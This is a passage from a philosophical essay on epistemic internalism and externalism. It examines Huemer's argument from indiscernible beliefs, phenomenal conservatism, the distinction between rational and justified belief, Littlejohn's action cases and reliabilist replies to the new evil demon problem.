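| Perfect eyesight, sticks exactly equal | 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1 = 0.000005 |

Here 0.01 is the prior probability that the sticks are close, and 0.00001 is the prior probability that they are exactly equal. The last two rows add up to less than 2 per cent of the total, so the probability that the sticks are exactly equal, given that they seem so, is less than 2 per cent.

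In the 2024 debate, Huemer discusses a related problem about propositions whose prior probability is zero. He replies that space might be made of discrete units, in which case two lines have some chance of being exactly equal. He also says that, because our vision has limits, lines only ever appear *approximately* equal. The first reply doesn't help here, because the prior probability in the table is already above zero. The second is more promising, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that if phenomenal conservatism is a necessary truth, a merely possible creature to whom two sticks seemed exactly equal would refute it.

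They give another example that doesn't depend on fine measurement. A painting strikes you as the most beautiful in the world. Suppose there are 100,000 paintings, the most beautiful one would strike you that way 999 times in 1,000, and any other would do so once in 1,000. The chance that you are looking at the most beautiful one is then just under 1 in 100, because each of the 99,999 others also had a small chance of striking you that way.

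Perhaps an appearance has a force that such calculations leave out. On what the two philosophers call the *oomph view*, having an appearance raises the probability of its content more than merely learning that one would have it. They regard this as the most promising way to state phenomenal conservatism in terms of probabilities, but it has an odd consequence. Someone with her eyes shut expects to see a coloured object when she opens them. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that nothing will appear to her, and that if something does appear, there is a 90 per cent chance that the appearance will be accurate. The probability that no appearance will deceive her is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 0.92. If having an appearance will raise the probability that it is accurate to 0.95, she knows in advance that, whether or not anything appears, she will soon be more confident than she is now that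 she isn't deceived.

These objections damage phenomenal conservatism more than they damage the argument from indiscernible beliefs. Suppose it seems equally clear to Vera that the dart is on the board and that it is dead in the middle, but she believes only the first. She can easily give a reason, since the exact middle is a tiny target. But the example does show that content can matter in a way that Huemer's list of relevant respects leaves out. Two appearances can be equally clear, firm and coherent with the rest, and still deserve different degrees of trust because one has a less likely content. For beliefs to be alike in all epistemically relevant respects, their contents must also be equally likely at the outset.

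### When an appearance is missing

In the 2024 debate, Lasonen-Aarnio described to Huemer someone who has an appearance that P but can't tell that she lacks an appearance that Q. Phenomenal conservatism seems to imply that she is justified in believing P but not in believing Q, and she would be unable to explain why she believed only P. Huemer calls the example opaque, because Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't say how anyone could get into this state. His best suggestion is that the person mistakes some other mental state for an appearance that Q. If she is justified in this mistake, he says, she can infer Q from the proposition that it appears to her that Q. She then has inferential justification for Q and lacks only the non-inferential kind.

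Vera's patches supply the missing detail without any exotic mental state. On day 57 the patch seems red to her, and on day 58 it no longer quite does, though she can't tell. If Huemer's reply works, she has some justification on day 58 for calling the patch red, because it still seems to her that it seems red. But that can't continue until day 100. On some later day, perhaps day 62, it will no longer even seem to her that the patch seems red, and she may be unable to tell that day from the one before. So the reply moves the undetected boundary of her justification by a few days. It also requires Vera to infer something about the patch from a belief about her own mind. Huemer's example is of someone who already accepts phenomenal conservatism, but a small child who has never thought about appearances couldn't make that inference.

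People may be worse at noticing when an experience is missing than when it is present. *Anti-luminosity* criticizes Williamson's argument about feeling cold, but rejects the claim that we always know *whether* we feel cold.

### Must we always be able to tell what a norm requires?

The patch example is compatible with a weaker principle than parity: if two beliefs seem to match, they differ at most *slightly* in justification. Ninety-nine slight differences can add up to a large one, so the principle has no absurd consequence for patch 100. It still counts against reliabilism, which implies a large difference in justification between Susan's two beliefs. It wouldn't exclude an external factor that made only a very small difference to justification.

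An internalist can defend the weaker principle by saying that we are never far wrong about our own appearances, so two that seem alike must be nearly alike. *Luminous enough for a cognitive home* (Fumerton 2009) defends the broader idea behind this, holding against Williamson that our inner life is importantly different from everything else we think we know. *Shelter for the cognitively homeless* (Reed 2006) likewise proposes a weaker kind of luminosity that Reed thinks survives Williamson's argument. But it is hard to show that large mistakes are impossible. People with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, seem to be very far wrong about their own experience.

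Internalists often want the believer to be able to tell more than this, because they think a norm must guide the people it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Carl Ginet, who argued in 1975 that someone who ought to withhold belief must be able to do so when she ought to, and so must be able to tell when she lacks justification. Chisholm went further and held that a person can work out, by reflecting on her own conscious state, whether she is justified in each of her beliefs.

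If Williamson is right, no interesting norm meets this standard. The rule that you shouldn't turn on the heating if you don't feel cold applies to the woman in the first moment after she stops feeling cold, when she may be unable to tell that it does. We could change the rule so that it applies only if she *knows* that she doesn't feel cold. But Williamson argues that knowing isn't luminous either, so she could break the new rule without being able to tell. The same goes for a rule about what it is rational to believe, in any sense of "rational", and for the internalist's own rule that we should believe what seems true to us.

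Sven Rosenkranz hopes to save a version of Ginet's demand by defining justification differently. He proposes that a person is justified in believing something if and only if she is in no position to know that she is in no position to know it, and he claims that Williamson's argument doesn't apply to this condition. Smith's *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?* examines that claim critically.

The alternative is to accept that even good norms sometimes apply to us when we can't tell that they do. The rule against going to bed angry, for example, applies to people who don't realize they are angry. Internalists could then ask only that a norm guide people most of the time. But some external facts meet this weaker demand better than some facts about appearances. Clara could have found out about her ear by keeping score for a month, whereas Vera couldn't tell that today's patch looks a little less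 red than yesterday's, however closely she attended to it.

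## Is a rational or blameless belief thereby justified?

We can rely on step 4 of the numbered argument only if every rational belief is justified, but many externalists think a belief can be rational or blameless without being justified.

Huemer wrote in a 2001 book that another word for what is justified is "rational". *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* collects this remark and similar ones by other philosophers, most of them internalists. But Huemer also states the internalist intuition in terms of rationality. If everything relevant seems the same to a person in two cases, he says, it can't be that she "ought, rationally," to believe something in one case and withhold belief in the other. An externalist can accept this claim about rationality and deny that it has anything to do with justification.

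### Blameless believers

Goldman drew a distinction of this kind in the 1988 paper *Strong and Weak Justification*. A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the believer's world. It is weakly justified if it comes from an unreliable process that the believer isn't to blame for using. Goldman's example is someone in an ancient culture who uses zodiac signs to predict the outcome of a battle. Everyone he trusts uses this method, and he can't find out that it doesn't work. On this account, Susan's belief in the unicorn is strongly justified, and her belief in the dog is only weakly justified.

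Other externalists distinguish a justified believer from a justified belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent Bach and Mylan Engel think that internalists confuse the two. Engel's 1988 dissertation, *Personal and doxastic variants of epistemic justification*, is about this distinction. Even a very careful person can form a bad belief in difficult conditions, so we may approve of her without approving of the belief. On this view, Clara, who has never had a chance to learn how often she gets voices wrong, would be justified as a believer, but her belief about the actress wouldn't be justified.

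Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel objected in 1990 that the two kinds of justification are more closely connected than this. It does sound odd to say that Clara is justified in believing that the actress is reading, but that her belief isn't justified. The distinction also fits the Absurd Speech poorly if it involves judging a person's thinking overall. Even if Susan were a very careful thinker who had one lapse, the speech would still show that something was wrong with this pair of attitudes. If instead we judge only how she handled these two beliefs, we seem to be judging whether she was rational.

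Blamelessness is a low standard. A person who is insane, threatened or coerced may be blameless whatever he thinks or does. James Pryor pointed out in 2001 that a brain in a vat can do better than be blameless, because it can form its beliefs in an epistemically proper way. The philosopher of law John Gardner's account of excuses helps the externalist here. Gardner thinks that an excuse shows that someone responded rationally to a misleading appearance, and doesn't deny that he was responsible for what he did. For example, a man might wander onto the set of an action film and defend himself against the actors. He had every reason to think that he had a reason to defend himself, but he had none, so he has an excuse and not a justification.

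Susan would have a similar excuse for believing in the dog. In the Absurd Speech, however, she *doesn't* believe in the dog, so by the externalist's standards she believes what she should. She is like a juror who votes to acquit an innocent man because she likes his tie. The juror's verdict is right, but she deserves criticism for how she reached it. *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* allows that someone can do the right thing and still be open to blame.

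### Real reasons and apparent ones

Stewart Cohen, an internalist, suspected in 1984 that reliabilists would separate justification from rationality only to protect their theory. *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* answers that moral philosophers draw the same distinction for reasons unrelated to reliabilism. If there is arsenic in your lemonade, you have a reason not to drink it, but you aren't irrational to drink it if you don't know about the arsenic. Bernard Williams objected to the view that people can have reasons that don't depend on their own motives, because it seemed to imply that anyone who ignored such a reason was irrational. T. M. Scanlon replied that a person can fail to respond to a good reason without being irrational. Epistemic externalists could similarly say that a person can hold an unjustified belief without being irrational.

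The paper proposes that rationality depends on a person's apparent reasons, and justification on the real reasons she possesses. Suppose Benedict has promised to collect Margaret from the airport tomorrow. During the night, maniacs surround his house with an impenetrable force field. Until he finds out, his promise still appears to be a reason to plan the trip, so he is rational to plan it. But since he can't go, the promise is no longer a real reason to plan it.

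Possessing a real reason takes more than its being there. The person has to treat it as a reason, and her doing so correctly has to come from her competence and not from luck. This excludes Norman, BonJour's clairvoyant, who has no apparent reason for his belief about the President. Susan does have one for each of her beliefs, because both animals seem to be there. Her beliefs would come out as follows:

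| | What it depends on | Unicorn | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All the reasons there are | Yes | No |
| Justified | The real reasons she has | Yes | No |
| Rational | Her apparent reasons | Yes | Yes |

What is wrong with the speech is that Susan has as good an apparent reason to believe in the dog as in the unicorn, and she ignores it. This explanation doesn't require the two beliefs to be equally justified.

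The "correct" row is separate so that false beliefs can sometimes be justified. Suppose a detective has good fingerprint evidence against the wrong man, and nobody has yet found the evidence that would clear him. The undiscovered evidence makes her belief incorrect, but the fingerprints are still a real reason for it.

### Does the argument work for actions?

Clayton Littlejohn, in *Is justification just in the head?*, calls Huemer's reasoning the *discernibility argument*. He describes it as relying on the principle that nobody can be required to respond differently in two cases that are indiscernible from the inside, and he tests this principle on actions.

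Agnes is locked out of her house and breaks a window to get in. In a second version of the story, everything seems the same to her, but the house belongs to someone else, and she owes the owner a new window. She owes it because she had no right to break the window, and she would owe it even if the owner were richer.

In the other case, a loan shark called Spike has threatened to kill Agnes. She waits in a bar, hoping that the presence of witnesses will protect her, but Spike and his men corner her and keep coming despite her warning, and she shoots him. In the second version, the men are actors in a play about gangsters, who reasonably take her for another member of the cast with a prop gun. Littlejohn thinks that onlookers who knew the facts should help Agnes against Spike, but should stop her from shooting the actor. If the actors knew what she was about to do, they would be permitted to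 shoot first in self-defense, but Spike's men would not. He concludes that she had a duty not to shoot the actor, although she couldn't tell that she did.

Some philosophers reject these verdicts. Marcia Baron argues that people who make such mistakes about self-defence can be justified, not merely excused. Michael Zimmerman concludes that a thoroughgoing internalist about action must hold that Agnes owes nothing for the wrong window that she wouldn't owe for her own.

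Even if Littlejohn is right about both cases, they don't refute the principle as Huemer words it. His principle is about what a person ought *rationally* to do, and Agnes rationally ought to act the same way in both versions. The cases would refute only the stronger principle that her duties must be the same. But Huemer needs a similarly strong principle about belief, because externalism is a view about justification.

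Littlejohn had already written a version of the Absurd Speech for action in *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism* (2011). We can illustrate it with a man who seems to remember promising two neighbours, Ana and Bea, that he would water their plants. He actually promised only Ana. He says that both promises seem equally real to him, that he seems equally obliged to keep them, and that he could easily keep both, but that he will water only Ana's plants, for no apparent reason. This is as absurd as Susan's speech. Yet he is obliged to Ana and not to Bea, so the absurdity can't show that the two obligations are alike. Anyone who thinks Susan's speech shows that her beliefs are equally justified needs to explain why her case is different.

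The same paper suggests that the speeches are absurd in the same way as G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. It would also be strange to say, "There is a biological difference between these two animals, but I have no reason to believe that there is," but that wouldn't show that biological differences must be detectable. The strangeness also disappears in the third person. We can say that a gambler's belief about his next hand is worse founded than his belief about the next marble from an urn, although he can't see why.

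This doesn't quite fit Susan. She never asserts that her beliefs differ in justification, so she isn't asserting something while disclaiming any reason to believe it. She only describes her attitudes, and the description sounds as bad in the third person: "She thinks the two experiences are equally trustworthy, but for no reason she accepts only one." So the problem is with her attitudes, as Huemer holds. But the man with the two promises has the same problem, and the comparison with him doesn't depend on Moore.

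### From action to belief

An internalist about belief could grant that external facts affect whether actions are justified and deny that this has any bearing on belief. Littlejohn argues that she can't:

1. Whatever justifies believing something also justifies being in a state that makes it rational to respond as if it were true.
2. Those responses include actions.
3. Whether those actions are justified can depend partly on external conditions.
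4. So whether it is justified to settle a question in favour of a proposition can depend partly on external conditions.
5. So whether it is justified to believe that proposition can depend partly on external conditions.

Premise 3 comes from the cases of the window and the gun. Premise 2 is hard to deny, because people act on their beliefs. Agnes shoots because she thinks the men are going to kill her.

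Premise 1 relies on what Littlejohn calls *normative coordination*. Agnes knows the law lets her shoot if the men are a threat. If she may believe they are a threat, she may also conclude that she has a legal right to shoot. If she shouldn't draw that conclusion, something must be wrong with the belief that led her to it. The same is true of being angry with the men. Littlejohn thinks it must also be true of pulling the trigger, so if she shouldn't shoot, she shouldn't have the belief that makes shooting the rational thing to do.

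The argument depends on this last step, but an internalist can say that a justified belief makes an action rational without guaranteeing that it is permissible. On this view, Agnes is justified in believing that the men are a threat, and it is rational for her to shoot, but she has only an excuse for shooting. Littlejohn finds this bizarre because it implies that she should keep believing that she ought to pull the trigger when she ought not to.

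Reliabilists should hesitate before borrowing this argument. Agnes's eyesight and reasoning may be very reliable, and reliabilism allows for justified false beliefs. If her false belief about the actors is justified in this way, reliabilism also implies that her belief is justified but her shooting is not. The external factor that matters in the bar is whether her belief is true. Clara's beliefs about the neighbour and the actress are both true, so acting on either would wrong nobody, and the argument doesn't show that one is better justified than the other. To distinguish them, Littlejohn needs the further view that people should believe only what they are in a position to know.

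### Abhorrent beliefs

A related argument challenges phenomenal conservatism directly. *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism* describes a culturally isolated terrorist to whom it seems that God owns everyone and commands him to kill innocent people, and an isolated cannibal to whom it seems that there is no reason not to eat strangers. Her victims struggle, but they don't speak her language, so she never hears their arguments. Phenomenal conservatism implies that both have some justification for their beliefs unless something defeats these appearances, and it's hard to see what would. If people are justified in doing what they justifiably believe they should do, the terrorist is justified in killing.

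Huemer would not accept this result, since he argues elsewhere that morality is objective. He could reject the principle linking belief to action. Littlejohn illustrates the problem with this using a pilot called Tom, who wonders whether to bomb a munitions factory next to a hospital. Dick tells him to regard the bombing as a necessary evil. After the raid, Harry, an ethicist, tells Tom that he did something horrible, and Dick agrees. Both men say that Tom believed just what he should have believed, but that he should have refrained from flying the plane even while believing that he ought to fly it. Tom thinks this makes no sense.

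In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson presses a similar objection against Paul Boghossian, an internalist who also thinks that intuitions can justify beliefs. The example is a Nazi, whom Boghossian calls Hans. It seems obvious to Hans that he should kill non-Aryans whenever possible, and none of his other beliefs conflict with this. Boghossian doubts that such a person could exist, because a real Nazi would love or admire some non-Aryans and would think human life precious. Williamson replies that a Nazi can easily convince himself that everyone he admires is Aryan and that only Aryan life is precious.

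Boghossian's main defence is to accept that Hans's belief is justified but deny that this would justify him in acting on it. He says that beliefs concern how to change one's mind and actions concern how to change the world, so it wouldn't be surprising if only the justification of belief depended on the person's perspective. He also uses an example from Richard Feldman, in which you justifiably but falsely believe that an action would have the best consequences. If actions are justified by their consequences, you wouldn't be justified in doing it.

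Williamson thinks that this objection mixes two standards, because it judges the belief by the person's evidence and the action by the facts. The link between them holds if we judge both by the same standard. If we use the facts, a person who is justified in believing that she should do something really should do it. If we use her evidence, then her evidence recommends doing it. Williamson adds that someone can't be justified in combining beliefs that all favour acting now with a failure to act.

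An internalist could answer that Hans may have no fully acceptable combination of belief and action, because what he ought to believe, given how things seem to him, conflicts with what he ought to do. Some philosophers accept dilemmas of this kind. Others say that everyone always has evidence for the true moral principles, so Hans's belief was never justified. Huemer can't easily say this, because he thinks a person's evidence depends on how things seem to her.

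In the later paper, Littlejohn prefers the window and gun cases because they involve mistakes about ordinary facts. Perhaps nobody can justifiably believe a false moral theory, but by an internalist's standards, people can surely be justified in believing that someone else's house is their own.

Huemer could say that Hans would be acting rationally, given how things seem to him, but not justifiably. That is much easier to accept than the claim that the killings would be justified. However, this reply separates rational action from justified action, so Huemer would need to explain why rational belief and justified belief should be the same.

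### The case for treating them as one

Cohen said that "reasonable" and "rational" are "virtual synonyms" for "justified". He told reliabilists who insisted on a difference that rationality is the concept epistemologists have been concerned with. *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* disputes this. It questions why rationality should matter epistemically if a belief can be rational without being connected to the truth, and it holds that we care about being rational because we care about being accurate.

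John Gibbons, in *The Norm of Belief* (2013), argues that justification and rationality are equivalent because the requirements of rationality are binding. If he is right, externalists can't dismiss the rule that Susan breaks in the speech as a mere requirement of rationality, with no bearing on what she ought to believe. But some moral philosophers question whether these requirements are binding. John Broome doubts that we necessarily have any reason to satisfy each of them, and Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be rational as such.

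In *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism*, Kurt Sylvan develops the view that the basic epistemic requirement is to respect the truth, and that a belief is justified when it manifests this respect. An example from *On Divorcing the Rational and the Justified* shows how such a requirement could depend only on appearances. Two people have agreed to be monogamous. One of them, suspecting the other, dresses up convincingly as an attractive stranger and is soon on a date with the unsuspecting partner. The partner can't claim to have been loyal on the ground that the "stranger" was the right person, because loyalty depends on how one responds to appearances. If respect for truth is like loyalty, then someone who responds well to misleading appearances respects the truth as much as someone who gets it right.

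Sylvan, in *The Possibility of Internalist Epistemology*, extends this to Littlejohn's cases. On his view, people's basic rights are rights against disrespectful treatment, so neither a falling rock nor a sleepwalker can violate them. It may make sense to have a sleepwalker replace something he breaks in your house, but a duty to repair damage doesn't prove that someone did wrong. Sylvan adds that there is nothing similar for belief, because "facts lack rights" and nobody owes them compensation for a mistake.

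The sleepwalker comparison fits the broken window better than the shooting. Agnes shoots the actor deliberately, yet it still seems that bystanders should take his side. Sylvan has to explain why without saying that she would violate the actor's rights, since she shows him no disrespect. Sylvan's point that facts have no rights is more damaging to Littlejohn, because an action can wrong somebody and a private false belief usually doesn't. This is a reason to doubt that actions and beliefs must meet the same standard.

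Sylvan doesn't support Huemer's version of internalism, though. He thinks justification depends on whether a person's thinking follows principles that are essential to having a mind, and that these principles can be hard to discover. He also denies that something's seeming true automatically justifies believing it, because the seeming may come from flawed thinking. If Susan had two seemings that struck her as equally good, and only one came from flawed thinking, his theory would appear to treat them differently, and she could give the Absurd Speech again.

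### Are the two sides answering different questions?

Both sides could be right if "ought" has two meanings. Littlejohn imagines that Agnes has promised to return Inge's book and can ask either Caradoc or Sebastian to take it back. Agnes's evidence suggests that Sebastian is more likely to do it, but she asks Caradoc, who returns the book. When Littlejohn asked people whether Agnes had done everything she should have, their answers were mixed, and he thinks both answers are defensible. *Objectively*, she ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, and she did. *Subjectively*, she ought to do what is best given her information, and she didn't, because she took an unnecessary risk. He follows Andrew Sepielli in calling people who accept both meanings *dividers*. *Debaters* think only one meaning matters, or that one matters most.

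Someone who separates subjective from objective justification can say that subjectively Susan ought to treat her two beliefs alike, but objectively she ought to believe only in the unicorn. They can draw the same distinction for a person whom a demon deceives. Huemer's argument would then prove something true about subjective justification but would not count against externalism.

Some philosophers worry that this turns the dispute into one about words. Littlejohn disagrees, because the two sides still differ over whether anything beyond a person's information matters to what she ought to do or believe. Allan Gibbard is suspicious of the objective "ought". He argues that you would ask what you objectively ought to do if you had an all-knowing adviser, but since you don't, your real question is what to do with the information you have. Littlejohn answers that we also need to settle conflicts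 between people who have different information. If Agnes and the actors all did what was best given their own information, they might have to fight each other, and answering Gibbard's question would not settle who was in the wrong.

That answer is much stronger for actions than for beliefs. Given all the facts, we presumably ought, objectively, to believe whatever is true. Internalists have never denied that true beliefs are better than false ones in one respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Huemer doubts whether an objective "ought" has anything to do with our concept of justification. Reliabilists don't equate justification with truth either, since they count Clara's true belief about the actress as unjustified. So they need a third standard that requires more than rationality and that a true belief can fail to meet. The real reasons that a person possesses are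 one candidate. Internalists can reasonably ask why we need this standard if we already have truth and rationality.

An external standard might help to explain rationality itself. Suppose a woman holds one ticket in a large, fair lottery and hasn't heard the result. Her ticket has almost certainly lost, but many philosophers think that she would be irrational to believe outright that it has. Some externalists explain this by saying that we ought to believe only what we know, and that she can't know from the odds alone that she has lost. This account allows that two people to whom everything seems the same are always equally rational, but it explains their rationality by a standard that one of them may be failing to meet. Declan Smithies replies that a suitable rule requiring beliefs to be rational explains the lottery case equally well, without appealing to anything external.

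## Is a deceived person's belief as justified as an undeceived person's?

A better-known objection to reliabilism than Huemer's compares two people with the same belief, rather than one person with two beliefs. In Graham's version, from *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Norma is walking around a park and accurately sees what is there. Vicki, in another possible world, is her mental duplicate, so everything looks to her exactly as it does to Norma. But Vicki is a brain in a vat, and a computer produces her experiences. The *new evil demon problem* is that Vicki's beliefs seem as well justified as Norma's, although hers come from an unreliable source.

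Descartes used a deceiving demon to ask how anyone can know about the outside world. The new problem takes it for granted that Norma knows a great deal about her park and that Vicki knows nothing about hers. The argument against reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets it out, is short:

1. People whom a demon deceives, like Vicki, are as well justified in what they believe as we are.
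2. They form their beliefs in ways that are completely unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

The conclusion follows if we are justified in our own beliefs, and reliabilists accept that we are. Lehrer and Cohen (1983) introduced the problem in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*. They defended the first premise by saying that justification is a matter of how well someone has pursued the goals of gaining truth and avoiding error. On their view, if a person has reason to think that her senses are reliable, an unlikely accident that makes them unreliable does not destroy her justification. Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*, added that someone whose belief fits his evidence "is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Externalists can give their usual reply that being blameless isn't the same as being justified.

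Lehrer and Cohen themselves admitted that there is some reason to say that deceived people are less well justified than they think, and they used two notions of Lehrer's to explain this. *Personal* justification depends on how a belief fits with everything the person accepts. *Verific* justification depends on how it fits with what remains after all errors are removed. Vicki has only personal justification. Susan, the clairvoyant brain, has personal justification for believing in both the unicorn and the dog, but if we remove her mistaken assumption that her senses are reliable, only the unicorn belief keeps its support.

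### One believer or two

Neither Norma nor Vicki could give the Absurd Speech, because each trusts her senses and has no two beliefs that she treats differently. If Vicki suspended judgement about everything she seemed to perceive, as simple reliabilism appears to recommend, she would resemble a sceptic, who may be wrong but isn't arbitrary. The demon argument therefore relies on a direct judgement that the two women are equally justified, which an externalist may not share. Huemer can instead point to a fault in Susan's attitudes that she could notice herself.

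The demon argument has an advantage too, because it tests internalism directly. Internalism is a claim about any two possible believers who are alike internally, and Norma and Vicki are two such believers, so the argument doesn't need Huemer's further step from two people to one. It also applies to factors that never vary within a life, which Huemer's argument can't cover. If total deception since birth removed justification, for instance, nobody could give the speech, but Norma would be justified and a Vicki deceived since birth would not.

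Another difference affects the externalist's replies. An externalist can give Vicki the same justification as Norma by finding some respect in which their shared way of forming beliefs is good. Susan has two ways of forming beliefs, and one may be good in that respect while the other isn't.

### Reliable where?

Some reliabilists deny the first premise. Graham, borrowing a label from Ernest Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response. Those who give it usually grant that Vicki is rational, which brings back the dispute about whether rational beliefs are thereby justified. Most reliabilists have instead accepted the premise and revised their view of where a process has to be reliable.

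In 1986 Goldman proposed that a process must be reliable in *normal worlds*, the possible worlds in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true. We believe that perception is a good guide to our surroundings, so it is reliable in those worlds, and Vicki's beliefs are justified. Goldman gave up the proposal within two years, partly because he couldn't say which general beliefs should count, or whose. He was also persuaded by an example, which he credits to Cohen, of creatures who detect "clairvoyance waves" as accurately as we detect light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance isn't reliable in normal worlds.

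A second proposal measures reliability in the *actual* world. Sosa and Juan Comesaña developed it by treating "actual" as an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking. When we call Vicki's beliefs justified, we may mean that her way of forming them is reliable in our world, which is true, or that it is reliable in hers, which is false. This has an odd result. As Graham points out, if Vicki says that her perceptual beliefs are justified, "actual" refers to her own world, and on Sosa's version she says something false, even though the same claim about her is true when we make it. Ask Zaar (2024), in *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism*, argues that the theory still needs a linguistic mechanism to explain how "actually reliable" works. Without one, it risks becoming the familiar claim that there are two concepts of justification.

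Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed a third measure, reliability in the believer's *home world*. They rely on the view that what a person can think about depends partly on the environment she has dealt with. Someone who grew up around a metal that only looks like gold would not mean gold by "gold". On this view, a brain deceived from birth couldn't have Norma's thoughts, so it couldn't be her duplicate. Comesaña had already pointed out, however, that the problem can return if the deception starts late. Suppose a demon starts to deceive a woman when she turns thirty. She has the same thoughts as we do, and she seems as justified the day after her birthday as the day before. The home-world theory is consistent with this, because her processes are still reliable in the environment that gave her thoughts their content. But the theory has trouble if a whole kind of belief is mistaken even in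 the home world. If philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured, the theory would imply that ordinary people's beliefs about colours had never been justified.

Tyler Burge's version is the most promising of these. For Burge, a perceptual state helps to justify a belief if states of that type are reliably accurate in *normal circumstances*, the circumstances that explain how the perceptual system came to represent what it does. Vicki's experiences are of a type that is accurate in those circumstances, even though she is no longer in them. The clairvoyant creatures' experiences are accurate in the creatures' own normal circumstances, and on Burge's view nobody's justification depends on who is talking about it.

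Here is how the proposals apply to Vicki and to Susan:

| Where the source must be reliable | Vicki | Susan's unicorn | Susan's dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world the believer is in | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified |
| Normal worlds | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| Our actual world | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| The circumstances that formed the source | Justified | Depends on its history | Depends on its history |

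In the second and third rows, Vicki's belief counts as justified and the verdicts on Susan are reversed. Susan may now believe in the dog but not in the unicorn, which leads to the Absurd Speech in reverse. Under the indexical theory, which speech she can give depends on the meaning of "actual".

Burge's view does better. If Susan's eyesight and clairvoyance both developed in surroundings where they worked well, and someone later put her in the vat, both her beliefs are justified and she has no difference in justification to report. But suppose her clairvoyance instead came from a blow to the head last week. It is as accurate as before, but nothing in its history made it a way of representing distant animals. Her dog belief then has a source of justification that her unicorn belief lacks, and she can't tell.

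One of Burge's examples raises the same problem without vats or clairvoyance. A rabbit's perception of danger may be mostly inaccurate even in normal circumstances, because fleeing from nothing does less harm than missing a fox. Burge says that such states don't help to justify beliefs. Suppose a hiker's impressions of danger are like the rabbit's, but she has never had reason to doubt them. It seems to her that there is a rock in front of her and, just as clearly, that something dangerous is behind her. On Burge's view, only the first impression supports a belief. Clara is in a similar position. She has never left her normal circumstances and is bad at recognizing voices in them, so assessing reliability in normal circumstances instead of actual ones can't help her.

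Graham instead objects that Burge doesn't explain *why* reliability in normal circumstances should still count when a person has left them. In his analogy, Scottish banknotes would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café. He looks for a better explanation in the idea that perception has the function of representing accurately. Madison, in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, discusses a "dispositionalist" reply, which claims that simple reliabilism needs no such change because it was already compatible with the verdict on Vicki. Just as a glass stays fragile in bubble wrap, Vicki's perception may keep its disposition to produce truths while she is in the vat, a disposition that Clara's ear lacks.

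### Do Norma and Vicki have the same evidence?

Other externalists say that Norma has better evidence than Vicki. If Norma sees a squirrel, her reason for believing that there is a squirrel may be that she *sees* it, which she couldn't do if it weren't there. Vicki only seems to see one. *Disjunctivists* such as John McDowell hold that these are different kinds of state that provide different reasons, even though Vicki can't tell hers from Norma's. Duncan Pritchard adds that Norma can know by reflection that she has the better kind. Susanna Schellenberg holds that both women have evidence from how things look to them, but that Norma also has evidence that only accurate perception provides.

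The most influential view of this sort is Williamson's, on which a person's evidence consists of all and only what she knows. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, considers it the best theory of evidence so far. It fits how people outside philosophy talk. A prosecutor, for example, cites as evidence the fact that the defendant's DNA was on the weapon, although a laboratory had to infer this. The theory also explains how jurors can share evidence, which is hard to explain if each person's evidence is her own private experience. But Kelly regards the new evil demon problem as the most serious challenge to it. Vicki knows almost nothing about the world around her, so on this theory she seems to have almost no evidence for her beliefs about it.

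Williamson argued in 2000 that deceived people still know how things *appear*. Vicki doesn't know that there is a squirrel, but she knows that there appears to be one, and that supports her belief. The objection is that people seldom form beliefs about appearances. When they look at a tree, they think about the tree. Kelly imagines two victims of a demon whose beliefs about their surroundings respond to appearances in exactly the same way, but only one of them also forms beliefs about how things appear. If evidence requires knowledge and knowledge requires belief, only that person has evidence. Yet the other person's belief that there is a red wall ahead seems just as reasonable. Williamson has since changed his mind, and now says that deceived people's evidence doesn't support their beliefs, and that we judge the beliefs favorably because they come from good dispositions operating in bad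 conditions. Kelly considers this a step backwards. He prefers to say that evidence includes more than what we know, so that even Vicki often has enough to justify her beliefs.

If clairvoyance can give knowledge, Susan knows that there is a unicorn in the field. On Williamson's theory, that fact is part of her evidence, so its probability on her evidence is 1. The probability that there is a dog is lower, since at best she knows that there appears to be one. Kelly's more generous view may let her believe in both. But if her evidence for the unicorn is much better, she should presumably be more confident of it. She would then have to say that the two experiences seem equally trustworthy but that, for no apparent reason, she is certain of the unicorn and has some doubts about the dog. This speech is milder than Huemer's but has the same fault.

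### How better evidence can leave a belief less justified

Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, draws out a consequence of such views that their defenders hadn't expected. He assumes that a person's confidence in a proposition should equal its probability on her evidence, and that the further her confidence is from that figure, the less justified it is. Mental duplicates have the same degree of confidence in everything. If one of them has better evidence, the same confidence will fit their evidence differently. With Norma and Vicki in place of his own pair, Silins's figures are:

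| Proposition | Confidence of both | Probability on Norma's evidence | Probability on Vicki's evidence | Who is better justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary belief | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | Neither |
| "I am not a deceived brain in a vat" | 0.999 | 1 | Less than 0.99 | Norma |
| "I had a banana with breakfast yesterday" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Vicki |

In the first row, one woman is 0.05 too cautious and the other is 0.05 too confident, so their beliefs are equally justified. The second row is what an externalist would expect. In the third, surprisingly, the deceived woman's belief is better justified. Norma remembers the banana and knows that she ate it, but she is only 90 per cent confident because she knows that her memory for such things is imperfect. Since she knows that she ate it, her evidence makes it certain, and her confidence is 0.1 too low. Vicki only seems to remember a banana,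 and her confidence is exactly right.

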